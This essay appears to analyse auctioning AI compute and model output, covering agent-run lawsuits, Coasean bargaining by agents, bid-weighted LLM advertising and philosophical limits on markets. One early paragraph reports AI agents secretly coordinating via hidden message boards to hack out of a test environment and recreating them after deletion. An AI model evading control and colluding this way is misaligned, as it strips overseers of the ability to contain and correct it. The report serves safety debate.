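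People also adopt products that work against their own goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that recommendation systems built to keep people on a platform can trap them in compulsive scrolling, and billions of people use such platforms. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can satisfy people's preferences by changing what they want, so users' satisfaction doesn't prove that the system respects them.

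Everyday use is an even weaker test of rare, serious failures. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether anyone can control the systems. It cites OpenAI agents that set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment, and recreated the boards after the company deleted them. Everyday tasks such as planning holidays would probably not have uncovered this behavior, even with a billion users.

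### Two loyal lawyers

Zuckerberg illustrates the balance of power with a lawsuit. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He doesn't say how much compute each lawyer would get.

Suppose Ana sues her landlord to recover a $2,000 deposit. Each has a perfectly loyal AI agent running the same model. Ana has the better case, so with equal compute she would win 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. But the landlord buys 100 times as much compute. Ana's chance of winning then depends on how much each tenfold increase in compute improves the landlord's odds.

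| Effect of each tenfold increase | Landlord's odds with 100 times the compute | Ana's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 80% |
| Doubles the odds | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Multiplies the odds by ten | 25 to 1 | 4% |

The last row describes agents that write many independent drafts and submit the best one. If the landlord's agent writes 100 drafts and Ana's writes one, each of the 101 drafts is equally likely to be the best. The landlord's odds are therefore 100 to 1 before considering the merits of the case, which reduce them to 25 to 1.

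The landlord could want this much compute without being rich. If a ruling for Ana would also force the landlord to repay 99 other tenants, the landlord has $200,000 at stake and Ana has $2,000. If the last row applies and each side maximises its expected gain given what the other spends, Ana spends about $74 and the landlord about $7,400. Both bid honestly, and most of the compute goes to the side willing to pay more.

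If each side had only $2,000 at stake, each would spend $320 and Ana would win 80% of the time, the same as if each had spent a dollar. That is the balance Zuckerberg hopes for, but together they would pay the compute seller $640, nearly a third of the deposit. An auction would count their higher bids as higher value.

A free allowance would help Ana. If she and the landlord each also got ten times as much free compute as she buys, the landlord's advantage would shrink from 100 times to ten. In the last row, her chance of winning would rise from 4% to 29%.

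### Whether extra compute keeps helping

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept producing better solutions as its budget grew, as measured by Elo rating, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, as in the last row of the table. A single long session eventually gained less than that, so after a certain point an agent did better by starting separate sessions. But separate attempts help only if the agent can tell which one is best, which is easier for a program it can test than for a legal brief.

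On other tasks, extra compute stops helping much sooner. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. On another benchmark, five of the six models' scores levelled off within the tested range when the models got no feedback on their attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that as agents' sessions grew longer, their accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. So once the father with the ill daughter has a capable model and a modest number of tokens, a richer user may not get a much better answer to the same medical question.

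A negotiation is closer to a lawsuit, because one agent's gain can be the other's loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts. When they made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reason for longer, the agents agreed sooner, but the division of the gains did not change significantly. Both sides apparently had the same reasoning setting, so this doesn't show what happens when only one side reasons for longer.

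A better model helped somewhat. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But Alibaba's most advanced model in the study, though highly capable, got only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) also found that paying for more computation didn't guarantee success. In its tournament of nine negotiating designs, the most expensive was not among the best performers for carriers in a balanced market.

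The evidence suggests that money will matter little for many ordinary questions and more for contests in which agents can compare many attempts. Even where more compute no longer improves a task, a rich user can do more tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines how economic returns change when one actor's inference budget grows faster than others' but its compute per task stays fixed. A landlord whose brief can't get any better could search more of Ana's records, file more motions or fight a hundred tenants at once. Each agent would be aligned in Zuckerberg's sense, but the results would still favour whoever bought more compute.

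### People and animals who do not bid

The other 99 tenants had money at stake in Ana's case, but they bought no compute for it. Even Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments leave such people out, because the payments cover only what other bidders lose. A gambling company might bid $60 for an hour of compute to find people who are trying to quit, and an agent loyal to the company would do that job well. If those people then lose $200, the auction still records a gain of $60.

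People who don't exist yet can't bid either. An investor might pay for research that helps future people, but at an interest rate of 5%, a benefit worth $1 million in 75 years is worth only about $26,000 today. The investor may also have no way to collect from the people who benefit. Most of the money for such research would have to come from living people who care about the future.

Animals depend on human bidders in the same way. When a poultry company bids for compute to work out how to fit more hens into a barn, its bid reflects the extra profit on eggs, and takes the hens' suffering into account only if customers would pay to avoid it. A charity could bid against the company, but its bid would depend on how much money its donors have as well as how much they care. Hens and future people can't vote either, so their protection depends on living people passing laws on what anyone may do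 with compute, however much they bid.

### Letting agents bargain

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks agents could let many of the people who bear such harms charge for them. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour will reach a deal that suits both if bargaining costs little. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them is too expensive, so governments impose blunt rules instead. Personal agents could do all of this in a fraction of a second. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using the street, and a truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, the agents would drop the price.

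Agents could also form coalitions. If all 100 tenants' agents joined Ana's case, both sides would have $200,000 at stake, and her chance of winning would return to 80%. Such coalitions would correct a weakness of markets and politics, where many people with small losses rarely organise against one party with a large gain.

Coalitions create a problem when every member has to agree. Krier proposes that homeowners privately enter the least they would accept from a developer, and that software turn their answers into one offer that pays them all the same amount. Honesty isn't always their best strategy, though Krier expects it to be. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 each and the tenth wants $20,000, so everyone has to get $20,000. If the tenth correctly suspects that the developer would pay $300,000 in total, she can demand $30,000 and get it. Krier also suggests charging people a percentage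 of the price they claim. That would discourage exaggeration, but it would also charge a poor owner who names a high price because she truly can't bear to leave.

Unequal wealth is harder to fix. Suppose a truck saves $3 by taking either Ana's street or Ben's, and its fumes would harm both families equally. Ana would pay $1 to avoid the fumes, and Ben, who is richer, would pay $10. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck pays Ana between $1 and $3 to use her street. If trucks have a right to use either street, Ben pays to keep the truck off his, and Ana breathes the fumes and gets nothing. The legal right determines who receives money, but the truck uses Ana's street in both cases.

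Krier accepts that wealth affects what people will pay, giving the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He thinks democratic politics should decide which rights people start with, which he calls a "constitutional choice". He also proposes vouchers so that everyone can afford a good agent, or a basic allocation of compute for people to spend as they like. For some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote instead.

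These measures would help, but a voucher for an agent only makes Ana a better negotiator. She still has less money to offer and needs $3 more than Ben does. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone today works no better than anyone else's. The comparison holds for tasks where extra compute soon stops helping, but a billionaire can also run a thousand agents at once. Equal votes avoid the problem, but then somebody has to decide which questions to settle by vote and which by auction.

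Some harms have no workable price. Krier writes that a person who wants to release a pathogen is not somebody to bargain with, and he leaves such cases to the state. Platformer similarly objects that Zuckerberg's essay doesn't explain how competing agents would deal with an irreversible engineered pandemic. The effect of agents on ordinary trades is still uncertain. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the cost of searching and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand.

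### Agents with their own money

In Anthropic's experiment, an employee told her Claude agent it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and got them. In the formula for a bid, b/λ, b is the gain in somebody's well-being, and nobody knows whether Claude has well-being. If it has none, the $3 reflected only what the employee was willing to spend on the joke.

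The question would become more serious if agents kept what they earned. An agent that started with $100 and increased it by 1% a day would have almost $3,800 after a year, enough to match more than 300 of the father's $12 bids. A company's profits eventually reach its owners, who are people. But if an agent spent all its earnings on compute to earn more, people would benefit only through whatever it sold them, yet its dollars would count the same as theirs in the auction. Giving agents equal budgets would solve this only if each budget belonged to a person, since an agent could otherwise copy itself to get more.

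In his essay, Zuckerberg doesn't consider it inherently harmful for AI systems to direct their own goals while improving themselves, provided that people direct the significant majority of all intelligence. But he says that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. With that advantage, a system running on 2% of the world's compute would have about two-thirds of the effective total. Limiting its share of chips would therefore not be enough, and an auction has no such limit unless the seller adds one.

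### Selling a model's words

Companies could also auction influence over what a model says. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction for advertisements that several companies write together. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Each advertiser supplies its own model and a bid, and the simplest rule averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids:

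q(t) = (b₁p₁(t) + b₂p₂(t) + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that advertiser i's model gives to token t, bᵢ is the advertiser's bid, and q(t) is the final probability. Suppose an airline's model gives the word "flight" a probability of 60% and a resort's model gives it 10%. If the airline bids $3 and the resort $1, the word appears with a probability of 47.5%. If they swap bids, the probability falls to 22.5%. The auction picks a word at random using these probabilities and repeats the process for the next one.

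The payments resemble those of a second-price auction. For a given random draw, there may be a threshold bid at which the chosen word changes to one the advertiser prefers. An advertiser that bids more pays only the threshold.

Dütting and colleagues tried the method on two fictional companies, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. When one bid was much larger, the ad usually promoted only that company, and when the bids were similar, it promoted both. With equal bids, one version of the ad promised a free fourth night at the resort, which was in neither company's instructions. In a test with two competing hotels, similar bids produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", names that belonged to neither hotel. Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix the confused names.

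They designed the auction for advertising space, but later work applies similar ideas to answers. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* balances what advertisers want against the reply the original model would give to a user's question. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) lets bids influence each segment of an answer, such as a sentence or paragraph, while trying to preserve the answer's quality. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends bidding over content to images.

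The balance between advertisers and users can depend on a single number, τ, which the seller chooses. Suppose the father asks about medicines, and the original model would recommend a cheap generic drug 90% of the time and a branded one 10% of the time. The brand's manufacturer values a recommendation at $2. A standard formula multiplies the branded answer's weight by e^(2/τ). The father then gets the branded recommendation 12% of the time if τ is 10, and 45% of the time if τ is 1.

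An auction of capacity affects when the father gets an answer, or how much work the model does on it. He can see that he is waiting, and the auction creates no incentive to mislead him. In an auction of content, he may get the answer at once and for free, without knowing that a manufacturer paid to change it. The manufacturer's bid reflects what it can earn from him, and he doesn't get to bid. A company that sold both capacity and content could leave people who can't afford compute with answers shaped by advertisers. Labels and a separate space for advertisements would reduce the danger, but an agent that took bids on its advice could not act only in its user's interest.

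### Wants and values

Even a bid from the user may be a poor guide to what that user cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are evidence of people's values, and that AI should not treat satisfying preferences as the goal itself. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and adapt them to what is available. Someone who has never had a good doctor may not think to ask for one. Preferences can also be incomplete. A woman choosing between a career abroad and caring for her parents may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other.

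Edelman and colleagues add that observed choices mix values with impulses, addiction and social pressure. Suppose a man asks his agent late at night to bid $20 for another hour with an AI companion, although he told it last week that he wanted to spend his evenings with friends. If the agent places the bid, it satisfies his current preference and the auction counts the $20. If it refuses, it overrides him. Zuckerberg says that agents should share a person's "goals and values", but he doesn't say what they should do when the two conflict.

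One way to find out what people value is to ask what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Edelman and colleagues describe a study that asked Americans how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants who first gave a religious instruction said on reflection that she should be able to talk to mentors with more experience. Participants then judged which values would make a person wiser in that situation. In a representative sample, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win. The study doesn't show that the method would work for disputes over scarce compute, where participants could lose something they need.

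Edelman and colleagues also propose market intermediaries that would bargain for many users at once and pay AI companies according to how much those users benefited, judged by the users' own values. A tutoring service might earn more when its students understood algebra, but nothing extra for keeping them online. This would require a measure of benefit that companies could not manipulate, which Edelman and colleagues list as an open problem. An intermediary might also judge users' lives too confidently, which is what Zuckerberg dislikes about the model that refused to write the school's letter.

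Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share some of Zuckerberg's doubts about a single system for everyone. They discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that under certain assumptions, a rational planner who respects unanimous preferences must maximise

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is person i's utility, a number that represents their preferences, and wᵢ is the weight it gets. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, whereas an auction in effect gives more weight to people for whom a dollar matters less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether anyone can put all these utilities on one scale, and they think no AI developer would have an incentive to build an impartial planner.

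They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected could agree on. An assistant would help its user, respect the user's considered values and avoid harming others. It could refuse the gambling company's request however much the company bid for the compute. This goes further than loyalty to one user and requires public agreement about what counts as harm, which will be easier to reach on fraud than on gambling.

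### Goods that money should not allocate

Some philosophers think certain goods should stay outside the market even if bidders know exactly what they value. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argues that different goods call for different principles of distribution. Money may properly buy a yacht but not votes, public offices or court verdicts. Inequality becomes much worse when success in one sphere gives a person power in all the others. Compute is difficult to place in this scheme because people can use the same chip to edit a holiday video or prepare a lawsuit. Walzer's approach would suggest rules for each use instead of one rule for all compute.

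Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people value goods in different ways, and that markets suit only some of those ways. A market responds to what people want regardless of their reasons, and dissatisfied customers usually leave instead of arguing. That works for video editing but poorly for a public decision, because citizens owe one another reasons and can't simply leave.

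Michael Sandel makes two objections to markets in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). One is that poor people may have no fair chance to buy, or may sell because they are desperate. The other is that buying and selling can change how people treat a good, which could happen even if everyone had the same income. His examples include lobbyists who pay others to stand in line for seats at congressional hearings, and Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who arrived late to collect their children. More parents then came late, apparently because they regarded the fine as a fee. Users who would otherwise let a medical emergency go first in a queue for compute might likewise feel entitled to a place they had paid for.

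Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend markets against this second kind of objection in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). Their principle is that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. When a judge sells a verdict, the sale isn't the basic problem, because a judge shouldn't give one away as a favour either. They also argue that the meaning of a payment depends on culture, and that people can change their attitude to it. On this view, if Meta may give the father an hour of medical research, it may also sell him one. If he is too poor to buy it, the remedy is to give him money or compute, and banning the sale would leave him no better off.

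This reply works well for medical research, since Ben's purchase harms the father only by using up scarce capacity. It is weaker for Ana's lawsuit. Her landlord is allowed to prepare a case for free, so by Brennan and Jaworski's principle it is also allowed to pay for help. But if 100 times the compute raised its chance of winning a weak case from 20% to 96%, buying preparation would come close to buying the verdict. A court could limit each side's compute. US federal courts already limit each side to ten depositions (sworn interviews before trial) unless the court or the parties agree to more. A limit on compute would be harder to enforce, because an agent can work anywhere, without the witnesses present at an interview.
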